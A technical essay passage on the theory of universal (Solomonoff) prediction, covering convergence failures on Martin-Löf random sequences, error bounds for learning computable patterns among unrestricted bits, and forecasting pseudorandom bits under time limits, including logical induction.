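In a footnote, Lattimore and colleagues say that none of their results depend on the choice of universal machine. This is compatible with the reservation, because their proof requires translated programs to stop exactly where the translation specifies, and a machine that can run every other machine's programs after a fixed prefix meets that requirement. A maximal semimeasure only has to give each string enough weight, which leaves open how much of that weight continues to the next bit. Whether the plain M fails on patterns therefore depends on a detail of its definition that does not matter for most theorems about M.

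### Random sequences without convergence

Solomonoff's guarantee that M converges with probability 1 applies to the sequences as a group, and it does not identify any particular sequence on which M converges. This is true even for pure noise, where there is no rule to miss.

Martin-Löf random sequences were the obvious candidates. In 1973 Levin showed that a sequence is random in this sense for a computable distribution μ exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every n,

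M(first n bits) ≤ c × μ(first n bits).

On a sequence that passes the test, M's total log loss is never more than log₂ c bits below μ's, however long the sequence. A sequence of 0s fails the test for the fair coin, because the coin's loss on n zeros is n bits and M's grows much more slowly. Sequences generated by μ pass with probability 1. Since the test uses M itself, it was natural to expect M to converge on every sequence that passes.

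A standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi contained a proof, which had a gap, that the universal predictor converges to the true probabilities on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*, asked whether the result was true. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, showed that it is false for at least one universal semimeasure.

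The counterexample is a sequence α built one bit at a time. The n-th bit is 0 if M assigns a weight of at most 2⁻ⁿ to the bits so far followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. By induction, the weight M assigns to the first n bits of α never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, their weight under a fair coin. Suppose the first n − 1 bits have weight at most 2^(−(n−1)). The weights of the two continuations add up to no more than this, so if the continuation with a 0 has weight above 2⁻ⁿ, the continuation with a 1 has weight below 2⁻ⁿ. Levin's condition therefore holds with c = 1, and α is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin. It is the first in dictionary order of all the sequences on which M's weight never exceeds the coin's.

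A program can approach α from one side by applying the same rule to its current estimates of M to get a provisional sequence. When a rising estimate changes a 0 to a 1, the provisional sequence moves later in dictionary order, and it never moves back. Hutter and Muchnik use this to define a hypothesis ν that spreads the coin's weight over only the sequences before α. Once the provisional sequence has passed a string, ν can safely give that string its full weight.

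Now follow ν's predictions along α:

- Where α has a 0, any sequence with a 1 in that place comes after α, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty.
- If a 1 comes next in α, every sequence with a 0 in that next place comes before α. After the first 0, ν therefore still has at least half of the coin's weight.
- Where α has a 1, ν gives it a probability of at most 1/2, so the gains that ν makes at the 0s do not accumulate.

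The last step is to form the mixture M′ = (8/9)ν + (1/9)M, which is also universal because it contains a fixed share of M. Consider a 0 in α that is followed by a 1. In the worst case, M's share adds half as much weight to the bits before the 0 as ν's share does, and adds nothing to the 0 itself. M′ then gives the 0 a probability of (8/9) / (8/9 + 4/9) = 2/3, while the correct value for a fair coin is 1/2. Such pairs never stop occurring and start at about a quarter of all positions, because α passes every frequency test.

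Normalising does not help M′, since it can only raise the 2/3, and ν has no missing mass after the empty string. The failure arises because no program can compute ν's probabilities, although a program can approximate them from below. Hutter and Muchnik give a second proof that uses only an arbitrarily small addition to M. It shows that either M or the altered version fails on α, but not which.

Levin's condition is too weak to ensure convergence because it only sets an upper bound on the ratio of M's weight to the coin's. On a typical sequence of coin flips, this ratio converges, and so do the predictions. On α, the ratio for M′ stays below the bound but oscillates forever.

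### How far the failure extends

M′ was designed to do badly on α, and Hutter and Muchnik could not rule out that some other universal semimeasure converges on every random sequence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed the existence of such a semimeasure as an open question. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* had already shown that a proof based on universality alone cannot settle the question. The answer depends on which hypotheses the mixture contains, as a mixture of two biased coins illustrates.

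Suppose one coin gives a 1 with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, and each starts with weight 1/2. On the sequence 0101…, both coins have the same total log loss after each pair of flips, so the mixture's loss never falls far below either's. If we put this mixture in place of M in Levin's condition, the sequence counts as random for both coins. But the mixture's probability for a 1 alternates between 1/2 and 3/8 and converges to neither 1/4 nor 3/4. Adding a fair coin to the class removes the problem. The fair coin loses 1 bit per flip, while the biased coins lose an average of 1.21, so the mixture's total loss falls below theirs by an amount that grows without limit, and the sequence no longer counts as random for either. Hutter and Muchnik cite a similar earlier result, that convergence holds for classes of biased coins that leave no gaps between the possible biases and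 fails for classes with gaps.

The same failure occurs with M's class, which is far richer than a set of coins. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, proved that no universal mixture (one over M's whole class) converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences.

Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), gives a version of their argument that also covers sources other than the fair coin. In the fair-coin case, α is constructed from M as before, and ρ is a hypothesis that gives each string the same weight as M does, except that it gives no weight to a string with a 1 where the rule for α would have chosen a 0. A program can approximate ρ from below, so ρ belongs to the mixture with some initial weight w. M and ρ agree on the weight of every initial segment of α, so ρ's share of the mixture stays at w along α.

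Wherever α has a 0, ρ gives the 1 no probability and gives the 0 only as much as M does. The probability that M gives to a 1 there is missing from ρ, so M's own missing mass is at least w times this amount. The fair coin is also in the mixture, with some initial weight u, and on α its share never falls below u. M therefore gives a 1 a probability of at least u/2, and its missing mass is at least wu/2 at every 0 in α. Because the sum of M's two probabilities keeps falling short of 1 by at least this amount, they cannot both converge to 1/2.

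The guaranteed shortfall may be tiny. If the shortest programs for ρ and the coin were 50 and 10 bits long, it would be 2⁻⁶¹, although the actual error could be larger. This argument shows only that probability mass is missing, so it does not by itself establish that the normalised predictor fails. Saarinen reports that Lattimore and Hutter proved a separate result for the probability of the bit that occurs.

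Saarinen's own theorems concern computable sources for which the probability of each next bit always lies strictly between some ε and 1 − ε. The earlier die, with probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6, is one example. Each of these sources has a universal semimeasure that fails on one of its random sequences, as M′ does for the coin. The first theorem states that a single semimeasure fails for all of them, but the proof constructs a new one for each source and therefore supports only the weaker statement. The second theorem states that every universal mixture has missing mass that does not vanish on some random sequence of each such source. Neither theorem covers sources whose next bit is ever certain, such as coin flips that are each written twice, and Saarinen leaves these cases open.

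Hutter and Muchnik construct a different mixture, W, that does converge on every random sequence. W combines a smaller class of hypotheses, which includes all the computable probability measures. The other members are nearly normalised up to some length and give zero weight to all longer strings, so each eventually stops affecting W's predictions. The class excludes the hypothesis ν that prevents M′ from converging. W can be approximated from below, but it does not dominate every lower-semicomputable semimeasure, and the known guarantees for it are weaker. Its bound on the expected total error grows with a hypothesis's position in a list of all the hypotheses, whereas the bound for M grows only with the logarithm of that position. Hutter and Muchnik also found no rate of convergence for W on individual random sequences.

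### Whether a set of probability zero matters

These results are consistent with Solomonoff's theorem. Under a fair coin, the set of Martin-Löf random sequences has probability 1, and so does the set of sequences on which M converges. The two sets must overlap almost entirely, but each can contain sequences that the other lacks. The sequence α is random, yet M′ does not converge on it. Hutter and Muchnik also show that, for some computable sources, every universal semimeasure converges on some non-random sequences. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that M's convergence is stronger than Solomonoff originally stated. With probability 1, M's predictions about the entire future merge with those of the true distribution, though not on every random sequence.

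The sequences on which M fails, including α, together have probability zero. The zero probability of α alone would not be a reason to dismiss it, because every infinite sequence of coin flips has probability zero. Hutter and Muchnik also prove a bound for finite amounts of data. They measure the distance between two predictions by adding up, over the two possible bits, the squared difference between the square roots of the probabilities. Suppose the predictor gives every string at least w times the weight that the true source gives it. Then, for any positive c, the probability that the distance reaches d at (ln(1/w) + c)/d positions or more is at most e^(−c/2).

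Wherever M′ gives 2/3 or more to a bit whose true probability is 1/2, the distance is at least 0.0288. If w is 1/1,000, the expected number of errors this large is at most 240 over the whole infinite sequence. Setting c = 20 shows that the chance of 935 or more is below 1 in 20,000. On α, M′ makes about 935 such errors in the first 4,000 bits and then continues at the same rate. Real coin flips are therefore very unlikely to lead M′ to make errors at this rate for long.

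Saarinen considers whether such sequences could appear in training data. They are typical of their source by the usual definition, which suggests that they could, but they are also constructed from M so that M fails to converge on them. Saarinen calls them adversarial and concludes that a Solomonoff predictor may still be suitable for tasks in which nobody is trying to deceive the learner. For lawful noise, the finite bound supports this conclusion more strongly than the word "typical" suggests. A definition of randomness that also required M to converge would exclude α, and almost every sequence of coin flips would still satisfy it.

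The same defence applies to part of the first failure. As with coin flips, if any computable distribution generates the odd bits, M converges to certainty on the even bits with probability 1. A program that chooses the odd bits, even with the help of coin flips, therefore has probability zero of producing a sequence like the one Lattimore and colleagues constructed. An opponent would need information that no program can compute, such as M's own predictions. A computable approximation of M lacks this protection, because an ordinary program can use Putnam's method to produce the difficult sequence.

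With unrestricted bits, no distribution makes the bad sequences improbable, so the defence is unavailable. A guarantee for patterned positions must then hold on every sequence that follows the rule. Lattimore and colleagues proved that no such guarantee exists for the plain M defined by a universal machine.

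## How fast the normalised predictor learns a pattern among noise

Lattimore and colleagues proved that if a computable rule predicts some of a sequence's bits and is never wrong, the probability that the normalised predictor gives to the correct bit converges to 1 over the positions where the rule makes a prediction. The other bits can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary who knows all the predictor's forecasts. With the plain M, this probability can fail to converge to 1 even when the rule is simple.

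The rule must be total, meaning that its program finishes on every possible string with either a prediction or a decision to abstain. The rule for repeated bits is total, and so is any classifier that returns a label for every input.

Someone who always guesses the likelier bit therefore makes only finitely many errors at the patterned positions, but the theorem gives no bound on the number of errors. Bauwens and Kuznetsov published the first bounds fifteen years later, in October 2026.

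### A proof that relied on an unpublished note

Suppose that the sequence so far is x and the rule predicts a 1. The error of the normalised predictor is the probability that it gives to a 0:

M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), which is at most M(x0) / M(x1).

To show that this ratio tends to zero, Lattimore and colleagues first find an upper bound on M(x0). Every program that contributes to M(x0) outputs x, which follows the rule, and then a 0, which breaks it. Since the rule is total, a second program can check each bit of the output as it appears and halt after the first violation. This turns every program that contributes to M(x0) into one that prints exactly x0 and halts. The halting programs for a string y have a total weight of 2^(−K(y)), up to a constant factor, so M(x0) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x0)).

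Since K(x0) and K(x1) differ by at most a constant,

error ≤ constant × 2^(−K(x1)) / M(x1).

The fraction on the right compares the programs that print x1 and halt with all the programs whose output begins with x1. On many sequences it tends to zero. In a sequence of 0s, for example, a program that halts after n zeros has to contain the number n, so its weight shrinks as n grows. But M's weight for n zeros stays above a fixed positive level, because one program prints 0s forever.

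The fraction need not be small for a long string. Andreev and Kumok (2014) point out in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* that it stays above a positive constant for the strings 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on. These strings do not invalidate the proof, because an infinite sequence can begin with at most one of them.

The proof requires the fraction to tend to zero along every infinite sequence. Lattimore and colleagues took this result from a 2010 note by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which they cite as a private communication. Andreev and Kumok received a copy from Miller and restate the result without proving it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov looked for a public version and found none, so most readers could not check this step of the proof. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's own bounds imply the theorem without using the note.

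### The total error can grow without limit

When a program of k bits computes an entire sequence, the normalised predictor's errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Some individual errors are still surprisingly large, because a program that contains the number t can copy the sequence up to position t and print the wrong bit there. The error at t is therefore at least a constant times 2^(−K(t)). This bound is far larger at a position with a short description, such as 2¹⁰⁰⁰, than at most of its neighbours. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the convergence on computable sequences as fast in its total number of errors but slower than any computable function. Both can be true if the large errors are far apart.

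Lattimore and colleagues suggested that a similar bound might hold for patterns, with a total error at the patterned positions of at most a constant times the complexity of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that it does not. For infinitely many lengths N, there is a string of N bits that obeys a certain computable rule and on which the total error at the patterned positions is at least

constant × log N / (log log N)².

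The rule can be as simple as "every even bit is 0". The same growth occurs for a classifier that labels every input 0, so the free bits cause it, not the difficulty of the rule.

This expression grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant ignored, it is about 1.1 for a million bits and 4.7 for 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also prove that the total error over N positions is at most a constant times k² 2ᵏ (log N)² (log log N)². For the simple rule above, the worst total error therefore grows at a rate roughly between log N and (log N)².

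Their lower bound uses a different string for each N. The main theorem of Andreev and Kumok implies that a single infinite sequence can have infinite total error. They constructed a sequence ω for which the fractions 2^(−K(x)) / M(x), taken over the prefixes x of ω, tend to zero but have an infinite sum. The repeated-bits sequence with ω as its odd bits then has infinite total error. If x is the first n bits of ω, a few extra instructions turn a halting program for x into one that prints the doubled string with a mistake in the last copy. M therefore assigns this wrong string at least a constant times 2^(−K(x)), and it assigns the correct doubled string at most a constant times M(x). The error on the n-th copy is at least a constant times the n-th fraction, so the errors also have an infinite sum.

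Andreev and Kumok can choose ω to record which numbers belong to a set, with a 1 at position n if n is in the set, where some program lists all the set's members. The set of programs that eventually halt also has this property. The total error can therefore be infinite even when the free bits are more accessible than M's exact predictions.

This result also shows that the corrected-copy argument fails here, because M's class contains no copy of the normalised predictor that always follows the rule for repeated bits. If it did, dominance would keep the total log loss on the even bits finite. In natural logarithms, the log loss on a bit is never smaller than the error, so the total error would also be finite, which contradicts the result.

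Lawful noise cannot produce this growth. If the free bits are fair coin flips, Solomonoff's bound on the expected excess log loss applies to the whole sequence. The true measure has no loss at the patterned positions, so all of the predictor's loss there is excess. The expected total error at those positions therefore has the same bound as on a fully computable sequence.

### Many small errors

An infinite total error is compatible with very good predictions. If the n-th error were 1/n, the total would grow without limit, but the squares of the errors would add up to only about 1.64. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the normalised predictor's errors behave in a similar way. Let k be the length of a program that decides whether any given string obeys the rule. Then for every fixed power γ greater than 1, and on every infinite sequence that obeys the rule,

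Σ errorᵞ ≤ constant × k^(2γ) × 2^(γk),

where the sum runs over the patterned positions. The errors must therefore tend to zero, which is the theorem of 2011. The bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. Each one has an error of at least 1/2 and adds at least 1/4 to the sum of squares, so their number is at most four times the bound for γ = 2.

The proofs are recent. Bauwens and Kuznetsov report that a detailed review by ChatGPT found many mistakes that they could fix and a major one in a theorem that they have since deleted. The central step of the upper bound is short enough to check by hand.

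### A game of weight and flow

The upper and lower bounds both come from a game that Andreev and Kumok devised to prove their theorem. Alice places weights totalling at most 1 on finite strings. Bob starts with one unit of flow at the empty string and directs it towards longer strings. Each string can pass on no more flow to its two continuations than it has received. The players take turns, and neither may take back what they have placed.

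Each infinite sequence has a score, which is the sum, over all its initial segments, of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's flow. Alice wants some sequence to have a large score, and Bob wants to keep the score small on every sequence.

Alice's weight on a string x represents the programs that obey the rule throughout x and then break it. A program can break the rule for the first time only once, so her total weight is at most 1. Bob's flow is a semimeasure, so if a program carries out his strategy, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the flow Bob gives it. M's error after x is therefore small wherever Bob's flow is large compared with Alice's weight. Neither player may reduce weight or flow already assigned, because a program that approximates M from below can only raise its estimates.

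If Bob could see Alice's final weights before he started, he could keep every sum at or below 1. At each string, he would divide the flow between the two continuations in proportion to the total weight Alice places on each side. Alice can gain an advantage only by waiting to see what Bob does, and an example with three strings is enough to show how.

Suppose she places 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on the string 00, and keeps the remaining 1/2 in reserve. Bob has to decide how much flow to send to 0.

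| Bob's flow to 0 | Alice's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| less than 1/2 | none needed | the sum at 00 is above 1 |
| more than 1/2 | places 1/2 on the string 1 | the sum at 1 is above 1 |
| exactly 1/2, all of it passed on to 00 | places 1/2 on the string 01 | the sum at 01 is at least 5/4 |

In the last row, Bob has to pass everything on to 00, since otherwise the sum there would already exceed 1. The half unit he sent to 00 can never reach 01, so 01 receives at most 1/2. In the second row, he has left too little for the string 1. Because Alice could still use her reserve, Bob can't send as much flow towards her first weights as he would like.

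Andreev and Kumok reach any target by nesting copies of such strategies inside one another, which raises the guaranteed sum a little each time. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that a target of s requires strings whose length is exponential in s, so strings of N bits allow a sum of order log N. The program for Alice's strategy must also contain N, which reduces its weight in M by a factor of (log log N)² for suitably chosen N. This gives their lower bound.

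### Bob's defence

Flow sent to a long string passes through all its initial segments and counts at each of them, which helps Bob. Suppose he wants only to prevent two strings on the same path from both having a ratio above 1/2. He waits until Alice creates such a pair, then sends the longer string just enough flow to bring one of the two ratios down to 1/2. After Alice's opening move in the example, he would send 1/2 to 00, making both ratios 1/2.

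Each unit of flow covers half a unit of Alice's weight at each of two strings, or one unit altogether. She has only one unit, so Bob never runs out of flow. The same argument works for any number C. Bob can ensure that fewer than C strings on any path have a ratio above 1/C, because each unit of flow covers 1/C of a unit of weight at C different strings.

To control the sums, Bob divides his flow among strategies for the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Bauwens and Kuznetsov arrange this so that on any path, fewer than i(i + 1)2ⁱ strings have a ratio above 2⁻ⁱ. The strings with ratios between 2⁻ⁱ and twice that value then add less than

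i(i + 1)2ⁱ × (2 × 2⁻ⁱ)² = 4i(i + 1) / 2ⁱ

to the sum of the squared ratios. These contributions shrink quickly as i grows, and they total 32 over all the thresholds. After a correction for the few strings with ratios above 1, Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain a limit of 268 that holds on every sequence, whatever Alice does.

If the ratios are not squared, the limit for each threshold is 2i(i + 1), which grows with i. Bob can choose better numbers when the strings have at most N bits, but about log N thresholds still matter, and each can add an amount of order log N, which explains the factor (log N)² in the bound on the plain total. For any power above 1, the contributions eventually shrink geometrically, but the limit on their sum is larger the closer the power is to 1. At γ = 1.1 it is about 57,000.

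The same defence proves the result in the unpublished note. Let Alice's weight on each string x be 2^(−K(x)). A program can approximate these weights from below, and they add up to at most 1. Bob's flow is at most a constant times M, so along every infinite sequence the squares of the fractions 2^(−K(x)) / M(x) sum to less than a fixed limit, and the fractions tend to zero. The proof by Lattimore and colleagues is therefore complete without the note.

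The factor 2^(γk) appears when the game is translated back into predictions. Bob's strategy depends on the rule, so its program must contain the rule's k bits and about 2 log k more to mark where they end. M gives this program a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ / k², and M's errors may be larger than the ratios in the game by a factor of the inverse of that weight. Raising this factor to the power γ gives the bound for general patterns.

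### Classifiers with a time limit

For online classification, Bauwens and Kuznetsov avoid the exponential factor by giving Bob a single strategy that works against every classifier of up to k bits. The program for this strategy does not have to contain the correct classifier, so the program's length depends only on k.

Bob now faces up to about 2ᵏ classifiers. If he added their weights together, the total could be about 2ᵏ times as large, and the exponential factor would return. Bauwens and Kuznetsov borrow an idea from the halving algorithm, a standard method of online learning. For each input, it predicts the label that most of the remaining classifiers give, then discards those that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining classifiers, so with a million candidates, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes before only one is left.

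In the same way, Bob sorts the possible histories of inputs and labels into k groups. A history starts in the first group and moves on to a later one whenever its label goes against the majority of the classifiers that are still consistent with it. Bob then plays a separate copy of the game in each group. For any sequence of inputs, the errors on the labels satisfy

Σ errorᵞ ≤ constant × k^(1+γ) × (log k)^(2γ).

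The classifier must run within a time limit that some computable function sets in advance. Without a limit, Bob could not list the candidates, because no program can determine which classifiers eventually return a label for every input. The limit lets him assign an arbitrary label whenever a candidate takes too long. It can be extremely long, but it affects the constant in the bound.

The argument also requires all the candidates to make predictions at the same positions. Classifiers do, because each predicts the label after every input. With general patterns, one rule may determine a bit that another leaves free, so sorting by majority no longer works. The gain applies only to powers above 1, since the plain total can still grow like log N / (log log N)². A predictor that treats the inputs as given avoids that growth.

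### How large the bounds are

The next table gives the main terms for γ = 2, omitting all constants. Any log k is in base 2. The first row bounds the sum of the errors, which is at least as large as the sum of their squares.

| Data | Bound | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully computable sequence | k ln 2 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| labels from a time-limited classifier | k³ (log k)⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁷ |
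| general pattern | k⁴ 2^(2k) | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 × 10³⁰ |

These are upper bounds, and the actual errors may be far smaller. The proof for general patterns uses only the weight that M gives to Bob's strategy for one rule, although M contains many other programs that could help it predict the same bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not give an example of a rule with errors anywhere near 10¹⁷ at k = 20, and their lower bound is about growth with N, not k. The table therefore does not show that general patterns are harder to learn than classifiers.

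Ignoring constants is also riskier in the last row than in the others. Switching to a universal machine that makes every program 10 bits longer adds about 7 to the bound for a fully computable sequence, but multiplies the bound for a general pattern by more than a million.

Kusum proved a much smaller bound for a different ideal predictor, which she builds with a reflective oracle. Its expected total squared error is at most (k/2) ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the length of a description of the rule. For k = 20, the main term is about 7. By comparing the predictor with a corrected copy, she also showed that if the rule determines bits exactly, the plain total error stays below k ln 2 plus a constant on every sequence. Unrestricted bits alone therefore do not force exponential bounds or infinite total error on a predictor.

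### Rules with random exceptions

Suppose someone labels films as colour or black-and-white and makes a random mistake one time in ten. The ideal forecast gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Solomonoff's theorem implies that the predictions converge to 0.9 if a computable distribution generates the films. Nobody has proved that the normalised predictor converges to 0.9 when the choice of films is unrestricted.

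Lattimore and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2011 and expected it to need a different approach. Their proof halts each program at the first bit that breaks the rule, but no single label can break a rule that allows both labels. The game has the same limitation, because Alice's weights represent programs that have broken the rule. Kusum proved that her reflective predictor converges to the rule's probabilities, with probability 1 under any distribution that obeys the rule. She states that this does not answer the question for the ordinary predictor. This is probably the unproved case that matters most for applications, because mistakes in labels are common.

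### Rules that may never finish

Lattimore and colleagues also extend their theorem to some rules that are not total. The rule's program may run forever on some strings, provided that it finishes on every initial segment of the actual sequence. Suppose the sequence consists of computer programs, each followed by the first bit it prints, and that every one prints at least one bit. A rule can predict these bits by running the programs. It would run forever on a program that prints nothing, but no such program occurs in the sequence. The normalised predictor learns to predict the bits. The bounds of Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not cover this case, because they require a program that can decide for every string whether the string obeys the rule.

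It is not known whether the theorem holds if a rule can abstain by never finishing. An example is a sequence whose n-th bit is 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it runs forever. A rule can run the n-th program and predict a 1 if that program halts. Its predictions are always right, but at each 0 it runs forever and never outputs an abstention. The convergence proof fails here because a program cannot find the first violation in a string if its check of an earlier bit may never finish. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for such rules.

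Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound in k holds for general patterns. They can extend the polynomial bound for classifiers to labels of any fixed length, but not to labels of unbounded length.

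## Noise that is only unpredictable for lack of computing time

The results so far assume that the universal predictor has unlimited computing time, so bits that some program can compute do not remain noise for long. For example, the normalised predictor learns the binary digits of π, even though no physical computer could compute most of them. Every predictor that people can run, including trained neural networks, has to answer within a time limit, which makes many computable bits look like coin flips.

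Bits are pseudorandom if a program determines each of them, but no predictor with less computing time than the program needs can do better than always giving the same probability. If the bits resemble fair coin flips, a time-limited predictor should give each value a probability of 1/2. It should give a probability of 1/10 to the claim that some very distant decimal digit of π is a 7, although nobody has proved that the digits of π are pseudorandom.

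A time limit also delays feedback. In the earlier settings, the predictor received each bit before it had to forecast the next. Now suppose bit n takes 2ⁿ steps to compute and the predictor has n² steps for each forecast. At position 1,000 it has a million steps, enough to compute only the first 18 bits. It will not have time to check its forecast for bit 1,000 until around position 2⁵⁰⁰.

### Sampling programs under a time limit

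*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015), a series of online posts, adapts Solomonoff's method to this setting. Let E be the slow program that generates the sequence. To forecast bit n, the method first runs E until a time limit, which yields a few early bits. It then draws random programs, short ones more often than long ones, until one reproduces all of those early bits within a separate time limit. These programs may use random bits. The matching program's output for position n is the guess, and the forecast is the probability that this guess is 1.

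There was good reason to expect this to work, because a corrected copy should gradually overtake a program that gives poor probabilities on some set of pseudorandom bits. But a program survives only if it gets every known bit right, so the relevant probability is its chance of being right on these bits given that all its other answers are right. The program can improve that chance by making its answers depend on one another.

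### A later answer tied to an earlier guess

A month later, Garrabrant (2015) gave a concrete sequence on which the method goes wrong. Let f(n) be a bit that takes about 2ⁿ steps to compute, and assume that no faster algorithm predicts it better than a coin that gives a 1 one time in three. The sequence is

- E(n) = f(n) at even positions;
- E(2j + 1) = f(2j + 1) XOR f(10ʲ) at odd positions.

XOR gives a 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is a 1. A predictor with n² steps should therefore assign probability 1/3 to a 1 at even positions and 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 at odd positions.

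Positions 5 and 100 are linked, because E(5) = f(5) XOR f(100) and E(100) = f(100). At position 5 a program has 25 steps, but computing f(5) takes 32, so it has to guess, and it answers 1 with probability 4/9. At position 100 it has 10,000 steps, which is more than enough for f(5) but far too few for f(100).

If f(5) is 0, then E(5) and E(100) are the same bit. A program that gives different answers at the two positions must get one wrong, and the method will eventually eliminate it. A program that copies its old answer gets both right or both wrong. If f(5) is 1, the two bits differ, so the program does best by negating its old answer.

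If a program ties its answers together and is right at position 5, it is sure to be right at position 100, whereas a program that uses the correct probability there is right only one time in three or two times in three, depending on the bit. The average advantage of tying the answers is about 0.92 bits per linked pair, or a factor of 1,000 after 11 pairs. But the forecast at position 100 now depends on the earlier guess, and is 4/9 if f(5) is 0 and 5/9 if f(5) is 1. At the powers of ten, the forecasts keep switching between these two values and never approach 1/3.

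After computing f(5), the programs should revise their probability for E(5). But they have already output that probability, so they adjust their answer about E(100) instead, even though f(5) contains no information about E(100).

This argument is only an outline. In the discussion below the earlier post, Garrabrant says that nobody has written up a formal proof, and that a proof would show only that the probabilities go wrong at one or another of the linked sets of positions. He also suspects that the same failure affects any method that samples programs by their complexity and their number of correct answers.

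Another post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposes fixing this by regenerating all the earlier guesses with the computing time now available, so that the predictor need not stay consistent with its "past dumber self". At position 100, it would first guess E(5) again, this time using the value of f(5). If f(5) is 0, the new guess is a 1 with probability 1/3, and copying it gives the right forecast. The post does not prove that this works in general.

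### One unresolved bit repeated many times

The second counterexample of 2015 defeats a wider range of methods. The values of f look like flips of a fair coin, and E(n) = f(q), where q is the largest square number up to n. Positions 100 to 120 therefore hold 21 copies of the bit f(100), and positions 121 to 143 hold copies of f(121). Computing f(100) takes about 10³⁰ steps, so the predictor gets no feedback on any of the 21 copies until long after position 120. The predictor should give a probability of 1/2 at every position.

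A rival predictor also assigns a 1 probability 1/2 almost everywhere, but raises it to 2/3 on a few special stretches. The first begins at position 27² = 729 and the second at (3²⁷)², or about 5.8 × 10²⁵. Later ones are so far apart that ordinary notation cannot express their positions. At each position in a special stretch, the rival gains 0.415 bits relative to the constant forecast of 1/2 if the bit is a 1 and loses 0.585 bits if it is a 0.

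| Special stretch | Copies of the bit | Rival's gain if the bit is 1 | Rival's loss if the bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 55 | 23 bits | 32 bits |
| second | 15 trillion | 6.3 trillion bits | 8.9 trillion bits |

Each stretch outweighs all the earlier ones together, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the most recently resolved bit. About half the time that bit is a 1, and the rival then looks overwhelmingly better than the constant forecast until a 0 reverses the comparison. A mixture of the two therefore never settles at 1/2. Adding a third forecaster that says 1/3 on the same stretches makes matters worse, because either it or the rival is then always far ahead. The mixture would give a 1 a probability of about 2/3 or 1/3 on almost every special stretch.

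The failure needs both the delay and the repetition, which together make the scoring count one lucky guess as trillions of independent successes. With immediate feedback, a predictor would see the first copy and could then forecast the rest with certainty. Without repetition, each special position would be a separate coin flip, and the rival would slowly fall behind, losing an average of 0.085 bits on each.

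A better method could still use a difference between the rival and the constant forecast. Suppose we alter the rival to forecast 1/2 at the first position of each special stretch and 2/3 at the rest. The altered version differs from the original at only one coin flip per stretch, so its lead over the original tends to infinity. No fast algorithm's lead over the constant forecast tends to infinity, and the rival's lead reaches arbitrarily high values but keeps collapsing.

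### Scoring only independent forecasts

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, proved a version of this failure for real coin flips. A forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and sees how each coin landed only after making all the forecasts for that coin. They score the forecasts by squared error, so a forecaster who always says 1/2 loses 1/4 each time.

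A gambler who is always certain of heads loses either 0 or 1 on each forecast. The latest coin accounts for more than nine-tenths of all forecasts, so the gambler's average loss is below 0.1 whenever that coin lands heads. The constant forecast then has an average regret of at least 0.15, even though it is the best forecast possible. If a second gambler always bets on tails, a forecaster can avoid high regret only by leaning towards the correct outcome on every coin, so no method can make its average regret tend to zero. Giving later forecasts less weight would help in this case, but Garrabrant and his co-authors point out that a sequence with even longer repetitions would defeat any fixed reduction in weight.

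When the EvOp algorithm compares two forecasters, it counts a forecast only if the result of the previously counted one has already arrived. It then follows the forecaster whose worst comparison with any rival is least bad, after penalizing forecasters further down its list. If some forecaster on the list gives the best possible predictions on a subsequence, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to that forecaster's.

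EvOp, however, converges slowly. In the coin example, it can use at most six comparisons from the first 111,111 forecasts, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on the time to convergence as very weak. They also give no guarantee when the best forecaster on the list is good but not optimal. Extending the proof from coin flips to pseudorandom bits would require a definition of randomness relative to predictors with limited resources, which they leave as an open problem.

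According to *Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, the problem is almost solved if the predictor can compute each bit before the next forecast is due. If the computation takes longer, one of the most valuable properties provably cannot be achieved.

### Prices for unproved statements

A few months after EvOp, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a way to handle pseudorandom bits without assuming that they are random. A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as "E(100) = 1", and revises these probabilities each day while a slower process proves or refutes the sentences.

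The probabilities act as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The traders are programs that buy and sell at the current prices, and each can take time polynomial in n to choose its trades on day n. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited gains while keeping its possible losses bounded. A loss is possible if it would occur under some assignment of truth values consistent with what the slower process has proved so far.

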